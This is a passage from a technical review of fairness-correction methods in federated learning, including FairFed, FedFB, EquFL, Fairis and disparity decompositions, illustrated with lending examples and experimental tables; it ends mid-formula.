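$$R = \sum_i \sum_{y} M(y \mid x_i, s_i)\, \ln \frac{\Pr(y \mid s_i)}{\Pr(y)}$$

and $M(y \mid x_i, s_i)$ is the probability that the model gives person $i$ decision $y$. The logarithm compares how often the person's group gets that decision with how often everyone does. If all groups get each decision at the same rate, $R$ is zero, and it grows as the rates diverge. The penalty has the same blind spot as reweighting. At a participant with only one group, the group's rate is the overall rate, so the logarithm is always zero.

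The penalty was less effective than reweighting. On the evenly divided Adult data, it improved three of the four measures, but not enough to reach the acceptable range. It also depends on the choice of $\eta$. A value high enough to reduce bias caused a sharp drop in the model's F1 score, which measures how well it identifies the favourable cases, and how well a given value works may vary between participants. Yu and colleagues tried a similar penalty on a model that predicts income, and it narrowed the equalised odds gap between the sexes by only 8%.

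### Changing the weights in the average

FairFed leaves local bias correction to the participants. When the server averages their models, it gives more weight to participants whose gap between groups is close to that of the whole federation. Ezzeldin and colleagues reason that local correction at these participants is likely to suit everyone.

In round $t$, let $F_k^t$ be the equal opportunity gap that the shared model shows on participant $k$'s people, and $F_{\text{global}}^t$ the gap on everyone's people together. Both keep their sign, so that a bias against women is distinct from a bias against men. The published version of FairFed, from the AAAI conference in 2023, updates the weights as follows:

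$$\Delta_k^t = \left|F_{\text{global}}^t - F_k^t\right|$$

$$\bar\omega_k^t = \bar\omega_k^{t-1} - \beta\left(\Delta_k^t - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Delta_i^t\right), \qquad \omega_k^t = \frac{\bar\omega_k^t}{\sum_i \bar\omega_i^t}$$

FairFed starts with FedAvg's weights. It then raises the weight of participants whose gap is closer than average to the global gap and lowers the weight of those further away. The setting $\beta$ controls the size of the changes, and $\beta = 0$ gives plain FedAvg. If a participant has nobody in one group who merits the favourable decision, its gap is undefined, so FairFed uses the difference between its accuracy and the federation's accuracy as the distance.

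In every round, each participant has to test the shared model on its own data, separately for each group. The gap between groups across all participants is a sum with one term for each participant, so secure aggregation can give the server the total without revealing any participant's results.

Suppose that three lenders hold 60, 20 and 20% of the records, and that their gaps in favour of men are 0.20, 0.10 and 0. Each has the same share of the federation's creditworthy women as of its creditworthy men, so the global gap is the weighted average, 0.14. The average distance from it is 0.08. With $\beta = 1$, one round changes the weights like this:

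| Lender | Old weight | Local gap | Distance from global gap | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.06 | +0.02 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | +0.04 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.14 |

Lender C treats men and women equally but loses almost a third of its weight. Lender A is the most biased, but its weight increases because it holds most of the records, so the global gap is close to its own. If the gaps stayed the same, C's weight would become negative in the fourth round. The standard implementation replaces negative weights with zero, according to *Fairis*, so C would then have no influence on the average.

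In practice the lenders would also correct their own training, so their gaps would change from round to round. But the rule by itself favours typical participants, who are the fairest only if the federation is already relatively unbiased.

The next table shows the size of the equal opportunity gap in Ezzeldin and colleagues' experiments. For the first three rows, they divided the records among five participants artificially, and the local figure comes from the best of three local methods. COMPAS is a dataset of US criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend.

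| Data | FedAvg | Local correction only | FairFed with local reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex, very uneven division | 0.174 | 0.052 | 0.017 |
| Adult, by sex, nearly even division | 0.180 | 0.014 | 0.013 |
| COMPAS, by race, very uneven division | 0.065 | 0.055 | 0.057 |
| Income in 51 states and territories, by race | 0.062 | 0.066 | 0.050 |
| Stress among hospital workers, by sex | 0.199 | 0.064 | 0.004 |

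On the Adult dataset, FairFed helped most when men and women were very unevenly distributed among participants, and it lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point. When participants were similar, it was barely better than local correction alone. On COMPAS it was no better than the best local method, although combining it with a different local method reduced the gap to 0.037. On the census data, where the participants correspond to real states, it narrowed the gap by about a fifth with almost no loss of accuracy.

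The last row is the weakest evidence, although its result looks the best. The three participants were groups of staff at a Los Angeles hospital, and the model used data from wearable sensors to predict whether a person was more stressed than usual. With FairFed, the model was right 55.6% of the time, compared with about 53% for always answering "no". A model that hardly predicts stress can easily have similar error rates for men and women.

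### Writing fairness into the objective

Minimising FedAvg's objective can make a model worse for a small group, just as it can for a small participant. Suppose a federation has 9,000 men with an average loss of 0.30 and 1,000 women with an average loss of 0.60, giving an overall loss of 0.33. A change that lowers the men's loss to 0.28 and raises the women's to 0.70 reduces the overall loss to 0.322, so it is an improvement under FedAvg's objective.

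A worst-group objective would reject the change. It is

$$\min_w \; \max_a \; L_a(w),$$

where $L_a(w)$ is the model's average loss on everyone in group $a$, whichever participant they belong to. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues developed an algorithm for this objective, FedMinMax, in *Federating for Learning Group Fair Models* (2021). Broadly, the participants report the loss for each group, the server raises the weight of the group with the highest loss, and the participants train with the new weights. The objective concerns people across the whole federation, so a participant can contribute even if it has nobody from some of the groups.

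Agnostic federated learning, which Mohri, Sivek and Suresh proposed in 2019, has a similar form but takes the maximum over participants:

$$\min_w \; \max_k \; F_k(w).$$

Agnostic training protects the worst-served participant, so it is a kind of participant parity. Mukhtiar and colleagues describe its aim as reducing the maximum loss among protected groups, which is accurate only in special cases. The simplest is a federation in which each participant serves one group and each group has one participant. Papadaki and colleagues give formal conditions under which the participant and group objectives have the same solution. Otherwise, agnostic training does not reduce a bias that all the participants share, which is the usual limit of participant parity.

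Even a worst-group objective does not guarantee a small gap. If one group's outcomes are harder to predict from the available data, its loss can remain higher however much weight it gets. One advantage is that making the model worse for the better-served group, which is an easy way to close a gap, does not improve the objective. Bounded group loss, a method by Hu, Wu and Smith cited in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), instead minimises the overall loss on condition that no group's loss exceeds a chosen limit. A limit of 0.5 would rule out both models in the example. If the limit is too low, no model can meet it.

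Other methods limit the fairness gap itself. FedFB, by Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021), targets the global gap. In each round, the server computes new group weights from the participants' results for each group, and the participants apply these weights in local training. FCFL, by Cui and colleagues, limits each participant's local gap and also tries to reduce the loss of the worst-served participant.

Zhang and colleagues combine both kinds of limit in FedFACT. In simplified notation, the objective is

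$$\min_{h_1,\dots,h_K} \; \text{Error}(h_1,\dots,h_K) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |G| \le \xi \;\; \text{and} \;\; |G_k| \le \xi_k \;\text{ for every } k,$$

where $h_k$ is the model that participant $k$ uses, $G$ is the global gap and $G_k$ is the local gap at $k$. A hospital network could require a global gap of at most 0.05 and a gap of at most 0.10 at each hospital. No gap can exceed 1, so setting every $\xi_k$ to 1 leaves only the global requirement, and setting $\xi$ to 1 leaves only the local ones.

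A fairness gap is hard to train on directly because it depends on yes-or-no decisions. It changes in jumps, while standard training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. Most methods therefore use a smooth approximation, but a model can satisfy the limit on the approximation while exceeding the limit on the real gap.

FedFACT gives a weight to each limit on the gap between groups, and raises that weight while the gap exceeds the limit. The algorithm uses these weights to set the penalty for each kind of error. If too few creditworthy women get loans, for example, wrongly refusing a creditworthy woman is penalised more than wrongly refusing a man. Each participant trains on its own records with these penalties, and its final model combines a shared model with a local one. A second version of FedFACT makes the correction after training.

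The disadvantage of most constrained and worst-group methods is that they reveal a lot about each participant's data. Ezzeldin and colleagues point out that FedFB and worst-group training require each participant to report the model's performance on each subgroup, such as women with a favourable outcome. At a small hospital, such a figure may describe only a few patients.

A direct constraint, as in FedFB, seems to work at least as well as FairFed's weights. In Ezzeldin and colleagues' own experiments on the very uneven Adult data, FedFB had a gap of 0.019, compared with 0.017 for FairFed, and FedFB was slightly less accurate. In an independent comparison by Yu and colleagues, FedFB had a narrower equalised odds gap than FairFed on three census tasks and an equal gap on the fourth.

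### Correction by the server

The methods so far need the participants to do extra work or report extra figures. Yu and colleagues' method, EquFL, which they published in January 2026, needs neither. The server works out a correction itself:

1. For the first half of training, the server runs ordinary FedAvg and saves the shared model from each round.
2. It creates 1,000 artificial records. To do so, it trains one of the saved models on them for a few steps and compares the result with the model that the federation actually reached some rounds later. It then adjusts the records to reduce the difference, and repeats this with other pairs of saved models.
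3. In every later round, it tests the current shared model on the artificial records and calculates which change to the parameters would narrow the gap fastest.
4. It adds that change, the calibrated update, to the average of the participants' updates.

If $g_t$ is the participants' combined update, the new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\left(g_t + \gamma_t \nabla F(w_t)\right).$$

Here $F$ is a smooth substitute for the fairness gap on the artificial records. For equalised odds, it is the difference in average loss between groups, among people with the same true outcome. The setting $\gamma_t$ controls the strength of the correction.

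The server needs only the shared models, which it already has, so the method should be compatible with secure aggregation. It also works with other ways of combining updates. When the server took the median of the participants' updates instead of the average, the calibrated update still reduced the equalised odds gap between the sexes in income prediction from 0.061 to 0.037.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on census data with the usual 51 participants. The gaps they measured are generally much smaller than those Chang and Shokri found on similar tasks, so the figures below can be compared only with one another.

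| Task and attribute | Measure | FedAvg | FairFed | Calibrated updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | Equalised odds | 0.0611 | 0.0490 | 0.0335 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.0934 | 0.0840 | 0.0266 |
| Employment, sex | Equalised odds | 0.0264 | 0.0252 | 0.0205 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.0108 | 0.0241 | 0.0085 |
| Health insurance, sex | Equalised odds | 0.0561 | 0.0565 | 0.0470 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.0357 | 0.0405 | 0.0262 |
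| Income, race | Equalised odds | 0.3402 | 0.3320 | 0.2980 |
| | Demographic parity | 0.2076 | 0.2180 | 0.1863 |

Calibrated updates had the narrowest gap in every row. Compared with FedAvg, they reduced the gap most on income by sex, by 45% for equalised odds and 72% for demographic parity. On income by race, where the gap was by far the widest, they reduced it by only 12% and 10%.

The largest improvement in fairness, on income by sex, came with the largest drop in accuracy, from 74.9% with FedAvg to 70.8% with the correction for equalised odds. On employment and health insurance, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. Chang and Shokri's local reweighting reduced bias more on their own income task, with almost no loss of accuracy. Their model and settings were different, but a federation willing to change local training may well reduce bias more and lose less accuracy.

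As a control in the same experiments, Yu and colleagues added random numbers to the average in place of the calibrated update. On income by sex, one kind of random update narrowed the equalised odds gap to 0.0446, a better result than FairFed's, and the model's accuracy was 72.2%. Another kind widened the gap to 0.0664. Damaging a model can therefore make it look fairer, and random changes can move gaps this small by a quarter. Calibrated updates did better than both controls on all four tasks, so they probably do more than disturb the model, but FairFed's modest gains may mean little. FairFed may also have had poor settings, since its accuracy on employment was 60.4%, more than ten points below FedAvg's.

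Yu and colleagues also proved two theorems. The first is that the corrected model converges to the best model FedAvg could reach, so the correction does not reduce accuracy in the long run. The second is that each round's correction makes the model fairer than the same round would have without it. But if training ends at FedAvg's best model, it also ends with that model's bias, even though each correction made the model fairer along the way. The proofs assume that the strength of the correction, $\gamma_t$, shrinks towards zero as training continues. In the experiments $\gamma_t$ stayed at 1, so the theorems do not apply to the results in the table.

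The method also depends on how well the artificial records represent real people. The artificial records include a protected attribute only if it is one of the model's inputs, so a lender that excludes race from its model could not use them to correct for racial bias. They also imitate the whole federation's training, which large groups dominate, so they may poorly represent a group with few real records.

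Finally, someone has to choose which fairness gap the server corrects. When the server corrected the equalised odds gap between the sexes in income predictions, the demographic parity gap also fell, from 0.093 to 0.063. But calibration, which measures whether a favourable prediction is equally reliable for each group, worsened by 22%. Combining the corrections for four fairness measures improved all four and left an equalised odds gap of 0.036.

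### When participants are dishonest

FairFed, worst-group training and the other constrained methods use figures that participants calculate on data nobody else can see. EquFL does not use such figures, but Yu and colleagues still assume that everyone sends honest updates, which is not a safe assumption when the participants are competitors.

A malicious participant can train its model to treat groups differently while keeping its overall accuracy normal, so defences that look for inaccurate or unusual updates may miss it. *Fairis* cites experiments by Kasyap and colleagues in which a single malicious participant increased the demographic parity gap by up to 90%. With FairFed, the gap on the Adult dataset still rose by 17% when the records were divided at random and by 46% when the division followed a protected attribute. FairTrade, which searches for good compromises between accuracy and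 fairness, had a gap of 0.049, compared with 0.442 for FairFed.

FairFed's rule can give more weight to a biased participant. In the example of the three lenders, B gained the most weight because its gap was closest to the global gap, although it was not the fairest. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, who published Fairis in August 2026, tested whether a participant could exploit this. On a German credit dataset, the attacker's weight rose only from 0.342 to 0.349. The honest participants there had gaps close to zero, so the attacker had to give up about four-fifths of its potential bias to resemble them. On two other datasets, it never came close enough to the global gap to benefit. The weakness therefore poses little risk to a federation of fair participants, but a greater risk where the honest participants are biased too.

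Excluding biased participants from training can harm the people the correction is meant to help. If one hospital treats most of a region's Black patients and its past decisions were biased against them, excluding it also removes most of the data on those patients. A participant may also show a wide gap between groups only because it has few people from one group, which makes its estimate of the gap unreliable.

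Fairis tries to reduce a biased participant's influence without removing it. Each participant reports the size of its local equal opportunity gap, $F_k$, and its weight is

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}, \qquad \eta > 1.$$

Since $F_k$ cannot exceed 1, every weight is positive. A wider gap lowers the weight, whatever the global gap is. The closer $\eta$ is to 1, the more heavily the rule penalises bias.

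For the three lenders, with gaps of 0.20, 0.10 and 0 and $\eta = 1.01$, the weights are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37. The fairest lender now has the most influence. But lender A has only 30% of the weight although it holds 60% of the records, because the rule ignores dataset size. A second version multiplies each score by the number of records and gives weights of 0.56, 0.21 and 0.23.

A participant with a low weight could still have a large influence by sending a much larger update, so the server shrinks any update longer than a limit $C$. Each participant can then move the shared model by at most $\omega_k C$ in a round, and this cap falls as the participant's reported gap rises.

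Trivedi and colleagues tested Fairis on three financial datasets: 1,000 German loan applicants, 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers, and Adult. Each federation had three participants, one of them malicious, who shared the first two layers of a four-layer neural network. The table gives the attacker's weight and the average equal opportunity gap of the two honest participants' models under the strongest attack.

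| Dataset | Attacker's weight: FedAvg | FairFed | Fairis | Honest participants' gap: FedAvg | FairFed | Fairis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.395 | 0.380 | 0.005 | 0.378 | 0.356 | 0.386 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.210 | 0.000 | 0.048 | 0.485 | 0.466 | 0.409 |
| Adult | 0.303 | 0.180 | 0.183 | 0.519 | 0.499 | 0.510 |

Fairis cut the attacker's weight sharply on the two credit datasets, but the honest participants' models became clearly fairer only on the Taiwanese one. On the German data, the attacker lost nearly all its influence, but the honest participants' gap was slightly wider than under FedAvg. (The paper's text reports an improvement there, from 0.390 to 0.364, which disagrees with its table.) With only three repetitions of each experiment, small differences mean little. The guarantee of a positive weight also offers little protection if the weight can be as low as 0.005.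 An honest hospital with that weight, and its patients' data, would have almost no influence on the model.

The strongest attack also reduced the attacker's accuracy by 11 to 20 percentage points, which an ordinary check could detect, so weaker attacks are a better test. On the Taiwanese data, an attacker that lost only about half a percentage point of accuracy got a weight of 0.198, 41% less than an equal share of one-third. On Adult, weaker attackers got an equal share or slightly more. Fairis gives a participant less than an equal share only if its gap is wider than average, and the honest participants' models were so biased that the attacker did not stand out.

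Without an attack, Fairis does not reliably reduce bias. When five participants shared the whole model, its gap was wider than FedAvg's on German credit (0.252 compared with 0.098) and Taiwan credit (0.231 compared with 0.161), but narrower on Adult (0.184 compared with 0.209). The wider gap on the German data came from ignoring participants' sizes rather than from weighting them by fairness. Each participant had so few records that its model fitted them perfectly, so every participant reported a gap of zero and received the same weight. The version of Fairis that takes size into account matched FedAvg on the German data and reduced the gap to 0.087 on the Taiwanese data.

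More seriously, all the guarantees assume that participants report their gaps truthfully. The attacker in these experiments trains a biased model and honestly reports its bias. A participant willing to sabotage the model would presumably also be willing to lie, and by reporting a gap of zero it would get the highest possible weight. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this as their sharpest limitation. They suggest a zero-knowledge proof, which could establish that a participant calculated its gap correctly without revealing its records. Verifying the participant's identity would not establish this.

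Even truthful reports can mislead the server. Suppose one lender approves all its creditworthy applicants, 99 men and 1 woman, while another refuses all its creditworthy applicants, 1 man and 99 women. Each lender treats creditworthy men and women identically, so each reports a gap of zero. Across the two lenders, 99% of creditworthy men get a loan and 1% of creditworthy women do, so the global gap is 0.98.

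## When fairness inside each organisation conflicts with fairness overall

As with equal opportunity, the demographic parity gap can be zero at every organisation but wide overall. Suppose two lenders, Northside and Southside, share a model and have 1,000 applicants each. Women make up 90% of Northside's applicants, and men make up 90% of Southside's. The model rejects everyone at Northside and approves everyone at Southside. Each lender treats men and women alike, so both local gaps are zero. But across the two lenders, 10% of women and 90% of men get a loan, which is a global demographic parity gap of 0.80.

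The global gap can also be zero when the local gaps are large. Suppose that each lender has 500 female and 500 male applicants, and that the model approves all the men but no women at Northside, and all the women but no men at Southside. Both local gaps are 1, the widest possible, but the global gap is zero because half of all women and half of all men get a loan. The two biases cancel out in the total, but this does not help the women who applied to Northside.

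Local and global gaps can even favour different groups. In the earlier example, 90% of Northside's applicants are women and 90% of Southside's are men. If Northside approves 20% of its women and 10% of its men, and Southside approves 90% of its women and 80% of its men, each lender favours women by 10 percentage points. Overall, though, 270 of the 1,000 women and 730 of the 1,000 men get loans, so the federation favours men by 46 points. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If both lenders closed their local gaps by approving fewer women, the global gap would widen to 56 points.

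A short formula shows when two lenders with no local gaps also have no global gap. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the approval rates at Northside and Southside. Let $p_w$ be the share of all women who apply to Northside, and $p_m$ the share of all men who do. The global gap is then

$$|p_w - p_m| \times |r_1 - r_2|.$$

In the opening example, the gap is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. It disappears only if the lenders serve the same mix of men and women or approve applicants at the same rate. Lenders have little control over who applies to them. They could approve applicants at the same rate, but if a smaller share of Northside's applicants than of Southside's can repay, Northside would have to lend to people who will default or Southside would have to refuse people who would repay.

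### Three kinds of disparity

Hamman and Dutta generalised this analysis to any number of participants, including those with local gaps. They measure unfairness by how much a decision reveals about a person's protected attribute. If men and women get loans at the same rate, the decision reveals nothing about a person's sex, and the measure is zero. If there are as many men as women, and all the men and none of the women get loans, the decision reveals a person's sex completely, and the measure is 1 bit. In the opening example, the measure is 0.53 bits.

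Let $Z$ be the protected attribute, $\hat{Y}$ the decision and $S$ the participant. Global disparity is the mutual information between the attribute and the decision:

$$I(Z;\hat{Y}) = \sum_{z,\hat{y}} \Pr(z,\hat{y}) \log_2 \frac{\Pr(z,\hat{y})}{\Pr(z)\Pr(\hat{y})}$$

Local disparity, $I(Z;\hat{Y}\mid S)$, is the average of the same quantity across participants, weighted by how many records each holds. It is zero only if every participant's demographic parity gap is zero, but a small participant with a wide gap hardly raises it.

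A small disparity in bits can correspond to a wide demographic parity gap. Hamman and Dutta prove an upper limit on the gap for any given disparity. If a third of the people are women, the limit for a disparity of 0.036 bits is 0.25.

They then split each disparity into two parts:

$$I(Z;\hat{Y}) = \text{unique} + \text{redundant}$$

$$I(Z;\hat{Y}\mid S) = \text{unique} + \text{masked}$$

| Part | What it means | Where it counts | Pure case with two lenders |
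|---|---|---|---|
| Unique disparity | Decisions reveal sex in a way that differences between the participants' populations cannot account for | Local and global | Each lender has as many women as men and approves only the men |
| Redundant disparity | The decision and the participant reveal the same information about sex | Global only | The lender with mostly women rejects everyone and the other approves everyone |
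| Masked disparity | The decision reveals sex only to someone who also knows which participant made it | Local only | One lender approves only men and the other only women |

Unique disparity is defined as the lowest local disparity possible across all ways of distributing the approvals among the participants. The overall approval rates of men and women stay fixed, as does the number of men and women at each participant. Redundant disparity is the global disparity minus the unique disparity, and masked disparity is the actual local disparity minus the unique disparity.

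None of the three parts can be negative, and Hamman and Dutta's four theorems follow from this:

1. If redundant disparity is above zero, global disparity is above zero even when local disparity is zero. Removing local disparity removes the unique and masked parts, but the redundant part remains.
2. If masked disparity is above zero, local disparity is above zero even when global disparity is zero. Removing global disparity removes the unique and redundant parts, but the masked part remains.
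3. When local disparity falls to zero, global disparity also falls to zero if and only if redundant disparity is zero. This is certain when every participant serves the same mix of groups. Redundant disparity cannot exceed what the participant alone reveals about a person's group, and in that case the participant reveals nothing.
4. Local disparity is always less than global disparity if and only if masked disparity is zero. Without a masked part, local disparity consists only of the unique part, which global disparity also contains.

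Hamman and Dutta's fourth theorem is too strong as stated. If masked disparity is zero, local disparity cannot exceed global disparity, although the two can be equal. But the theorem's "only if" is wrong, because by their own equations local disparity is lower than global disparity whenever masked disparity is smaller than redundant disparity, even if it is not zero. In one of their experiments, masked disparity was 0.0014 bits, yet local disparity was 0.0014 bits and global disparity was 0.0431 bits.

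By that theorem, a federation without masked disparity that achieves global fairness also achieves local fairness. Masked disparity is absent if, once the decision is known, the participant's identity reveals nothing more about a person's group.

### Local correction on three divisions of the same data

To see how the three parts arise in training, Hamman and Dutta trained models with FedAvg on the Adult census records, with sex as the protected attribute. They divided the records between two participants in three ways:

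- at random;
- mostly by sex, so that one participant had 90% women;
- by sex and income together, so that one participant had mainly high-earning men and low-earning women, and the other had mainly high-earning women and low-earning men.

They then repeated the training with a local correction. Each participant added to its loss a penalty for its own demographic parity gap, at a strength that kept accuracy similar. The table gives the results in bits.

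| Division | Local penalty | Local disparity | Global disparity | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0 | 0 |
| | Yes | 0.0062 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 | 0 | 0 |
| By sex | No | 0.0014 | 0.0431 | 0 | 0.0431 | 0.0014 |
| | Yes | 0.0110 | 0.0626 | 0 | 0.0626 | 0.0110 |
| By sex and income | No | 0.1761 | 0.0317 | 0 | 0.0317 | 0.1761 |
| | Yes | 0.0935 | 0.0418 | 0.0053 | 0.0365 | 0.0882 |

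With the random division, the penalty cut both disparities by 83%. With the division by sex, there was almost no local disparity to correct, and both disparities rose. With the division by sex and income, local disparity, which the penalty was meant to reduce, fell by almost half, while global disparity rose by about a third. Hamman and Dutta conclude that the penalty made matters worse in this case too, but that is true only of global disparity.

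The division by sex resembles many real federations. Hamman and Dutta give the example of one hospital that mainly serves White patients and another that mainly serves Black patients. The division by sex and income is more contrived, and they accept that such an extreme pattern may not always occur in practice. In a related experiment, they moved gradually from a nearly random division to this one. Local disparity rose from 0.040 to 0.164 bits, while global disparity fell from 0.037 to 0.015 bits and accuracy fell only from 85.1% to 84.3%. A federation that tracked only accuracy and global fairness would have concluded that its model was getting fairer.

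The three parts describe the pattern of a model's decisions, not its cause. When Hamman and Dutta gave two participants equal numbers of records but put all the women at one of them, unique disparity fell from 0.034 bits to zero. Yet the participant that served both sexes had a disparity of about 0.037 bits, so the model still treated men and women differently. Unique disparity was zero because the overall difference could have come entirely from where people applied, although it did not. A unique disparity of zero therefore does not show that a federation's model ignores sex.

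Established methods show the same conflict. *LoGoFair* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared FCFL, which limits local gaps, with FedFB, which targets the global gap. The more the participants' data differed, the worse each method did on the type of gap it was not designed to reduce.

### The best accuracy that any method can reach

A federation can always meet both local and global fairness limits by making the same decision for everyone. Zhang and colleagues use this fact in FedFACT to show that a model can satisfy any combination of these limits. The important question is how much the limits reduce accuracy.

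Suppose that 40% of applicants at Northside and 80% at Southside would repay, with no difference between men and women at either lender. A perfect model would approve exactly the applicants who would repay. It would have no local gaps, but across both lenders 44% of women and 76% of men would get loans, a global gap of 0.32. The table shows how accurate a model can be under different requirements for demographic parity.

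| Requirement | Fewest wrong decisions among 2,000 | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| No local gaps | 0 | 100% |
| No global gap | 320 | 84% |
| No local or global gap | 400 | 80% |

Closing the global gap requires 320 wrong decisions, such as lending to 320 women who will not repay. Closing all the gaps requires 400, because both lenders must approve applicants at the same rate, and the difference between 40% and 80% of 1,000 applicants is 400 people. If a global gap of up to 0.08 is allowed, the best accuracy with no local gaps rises from 80% to 85%.

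Hamman and Dutta's optimisation problem makes this calculation for any number of participants, with disparity measured in bits:

$$\min_Q \; \Pr_Q(\hat{Y} \ne Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I_Q(Z;\hat{Y}) \le \epsilon_g \;\text{ and }\; I_Q(Z;\hat{Y}\mid S) \le \epsilon_l$$

Here $Q$ ranges over every possible pattern of decisions for people with a given group, participant and true outcome, with the number of people in each category held fixed. The limits $\epsilon_g$ and $\epsilon_l$ are the most global and local disparity allowed. Hamman and Dutta prove that the problem is convex, so standard software can find the true minimum rather than a solution that is only better than its neighbours. The calculation needs only the participants' counts for each combination of group and outcome, not individual records.

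The answer is an upper limit on accuracy for every method, because every model produces some pattern of decisions. Pooling the same records or giving each participant its own model would not raise this limit. In one of Hamman and Dutta's artificial datasets, where groups were very unevenly distributed between two participants, a model with no local or global disparity could be at most 64% accurate.

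The calculation also shows which limit reduces accuracy more when tightened. Where redundant disparity dominates, tightening the global limit reduces accuracy, while tightening the local one has almost no effect on it. Where masked disparity dominates, tightening the local limit reduces accuracy and tightening the global one barely does. With mainly unique disparity, both limits reduce accuracy by about the same amount. Knowing this could keep a federation from spending months on a better algorithm when the obstacle is who its members serve.

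However, the ceiling is generous, because the calculation allows decisions to depend on the true outcome, which a real lender does not know. For the Adult data, Hamman and Dutta used a stricter version, limited to decisions that a federation could derive from an already trained model. Accuracy here also means agreement with the recorded outcomes. If those outcomes are past decisions that disfavoured women, some of the lost accuracy may come from correcting that bias.

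The conflict also depends on the fairness measure. A perfect model always satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds. Any conflict between local and global fairness under those measures therefore comes from the model's mistakes, and a better model could reduce it. Under demographic parity, the conflict can remain even with a perfect model.

### Correcting decisions after training

The local and global gaps depend only on how often the model makes each decision for each group at each participant. A federation can therefore train a model as usual and adjust those rates afterwards. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, do this in four steps:

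1. The participants train a model with FedAvg.
2. Each participant counts how often the model is right for each combination of group and true outcome, and sends the server these figures.
3. The server calculates the most accurate set of rates that satisfies the local and global limits.
4. Each participant adjusts its decisions at random, with probabilities that produce those rates.

For equalised odds, let $z_{ak}^y$ be the share of correct decisions among people in group $a$ at participant $k$ whose true outcome is $y$. Let $p_{ak}^y$ be these people's share of the whole federation, and $\pi_{ak}^y$ their share of everyone with the same group and outcome. The server solves

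$$\max_z \sum_{a,k,y} p_{ak}^y\, z_{ak}^y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left|\sum_k \pi_{1k}^y z_{1k}^y - \sum_k \pi_{0k}^y z_{0k}^y\right| \le \epsilon_0 \;\text{ and }\; \left|z_{1k}^y - z_{0k}^y\right| \le \epsilon_k.$$

The objective is to maximise accuracy, with $\epsilon_0$ as the global limit and $\epsilon_k$ as the local limit at participant $k$. A further condition restricts the rates to those a participant can achieve by following the model's decision for some people and giving the others a fixed answer. Accuracy and the constrained quantities are all weighted sums of the unknown rates, so this is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly.

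The most accurate way to close a fairness gap may help nobody. In the first section's example, the lender's model approved 90% of creditworthy men and 72% of creditworthy women. Duan and colleagues' method, which maximises accuracy, would close this equal opportunity gap by refusing one man in five regardless of what the model recommends. Creditworthy men's approval rate would fall to 72%, women's would stay the same, and overall accuracy would fall from 78.5% to 75.5%. Raising creditworthy women's approval rate to 90% instead would mean approving 64% of all women regardless of the model's recommendation, and accuracy would fall to about 70%.

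One experiment on the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, had two participants, one holding the data of people with a PhD and the other everyone else's. The FedAvg model was 84.83% accurate, with demographic parity gaps of 0.287 (local) and 0.215 (global). The corrected model was 81.30% accurate, with gaps of 0.019 and 0.015. These figures are without privacy noise, which widened the gaps again.

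About 76% of the people in Adult earn no more than $50,000, so a model that predicted this for everyone would be about 76% accurate and have no gaps. The correction reduced accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, which was about 40% of FedAvg's advantage over that model.

In their main experiments, Duan and colleagues measured demographic parity on Adult, equal opportunity between white and non-white people on health insurance data from 50 states, and equalised odds between the sexes on photographs of skin lesions. The lesion task had four possible diagnoses and five participants, each with patients from a different age group. The local gap in the table is the average over participants.

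| Data | Correction | Local gap | Global gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | None (FedAvg) | 0.287 | 0.226 | 84.5% |
| | Local only | 0.044 | 0.023 | 81.0% |
| | Global only | 0.155 | 0.003 | 81.0% |
| | Both | 0.039 | 0.003 | 81.0% |
| Health insurance | None (FedAvg) | 0.103 | 0.062 | 77.8% |
| | Local only | 0.048 | 0.020 | 76.5% |
| | Global only | 0.163 | 0.001 | 76.6% |
| | Both | 0.041 | 0.001 | 76.4% |
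| Skin lesions | None (FedAvg) | 0.421 | 0.198 | 75.4% |
| | Local only | 0.116 | 0.161 | 69.5% |
| | Global only | 0.241 | 0.048 | 74.9% |
| | Both | 0.113 | 0.056 | 69.4% |

The conflict is clearest in the health insurance data, where correcting only the global gap almost eliminated that gap but widened the average local gap by 58%. On skin lesions, correcting only the local gaps left most of the global gap in place. Correcting both worked on all three datasets and reduced accuracy hardly more than the local correction alone. A federation that already corrects for local fairness may therefore be able to add global fairness with little further loss of accuracy, at least on data like these.

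The conflict depends on how similar the participants are. Duan and colleagues also varied the share of women at each participant in the skin lesion data while holding the local gap to 0.05. When every participant had 40% women, tightening the global limit from 0.3 to 0.05 did not reduce accuracy. When the share ranged from 10% to 90% across participants, the same change reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 70.1%. Hamman and Dutta's theory predicts this kind of pattern, because local fairness guarantees global fairness when all participants serve the same mix of groups.

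The corrections also missed their targets. Duan and colleagues set every limit they enforced to 0.01, but with both corrections applied, the average local gap was 0.039 on Adult and 0.113 on skin lesions. These averages can hide a much wider gap at a single participant. Zhang and colleagues had the same problem with FedFACT and attribute it to the limited number of records. A participant calculates its correction from one sample of people and applies it to others, and for a small group the two samples can differ considerably.

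### A different threshold for each group and participant

Giving some people a fixed answer regardless of their records is a crude way to change an approval rate. It is more accurate to change the decisions of people near the borderline, and this is how LoGoFair works. Let $\eta$ be a person's probability of repaying, according to the model. Without fairness limits, the most accurate rule is to approve everyone for whom $\eta$ is at least ½. For demographic parity, Zhang and colleagues' formula amounts to replacing ½ with the threshold

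$$t_{a,k} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a}{2}\left(\frac{\lambda}{p_a} + \frac{\mu_k}{p_{a,k}}\right),$$

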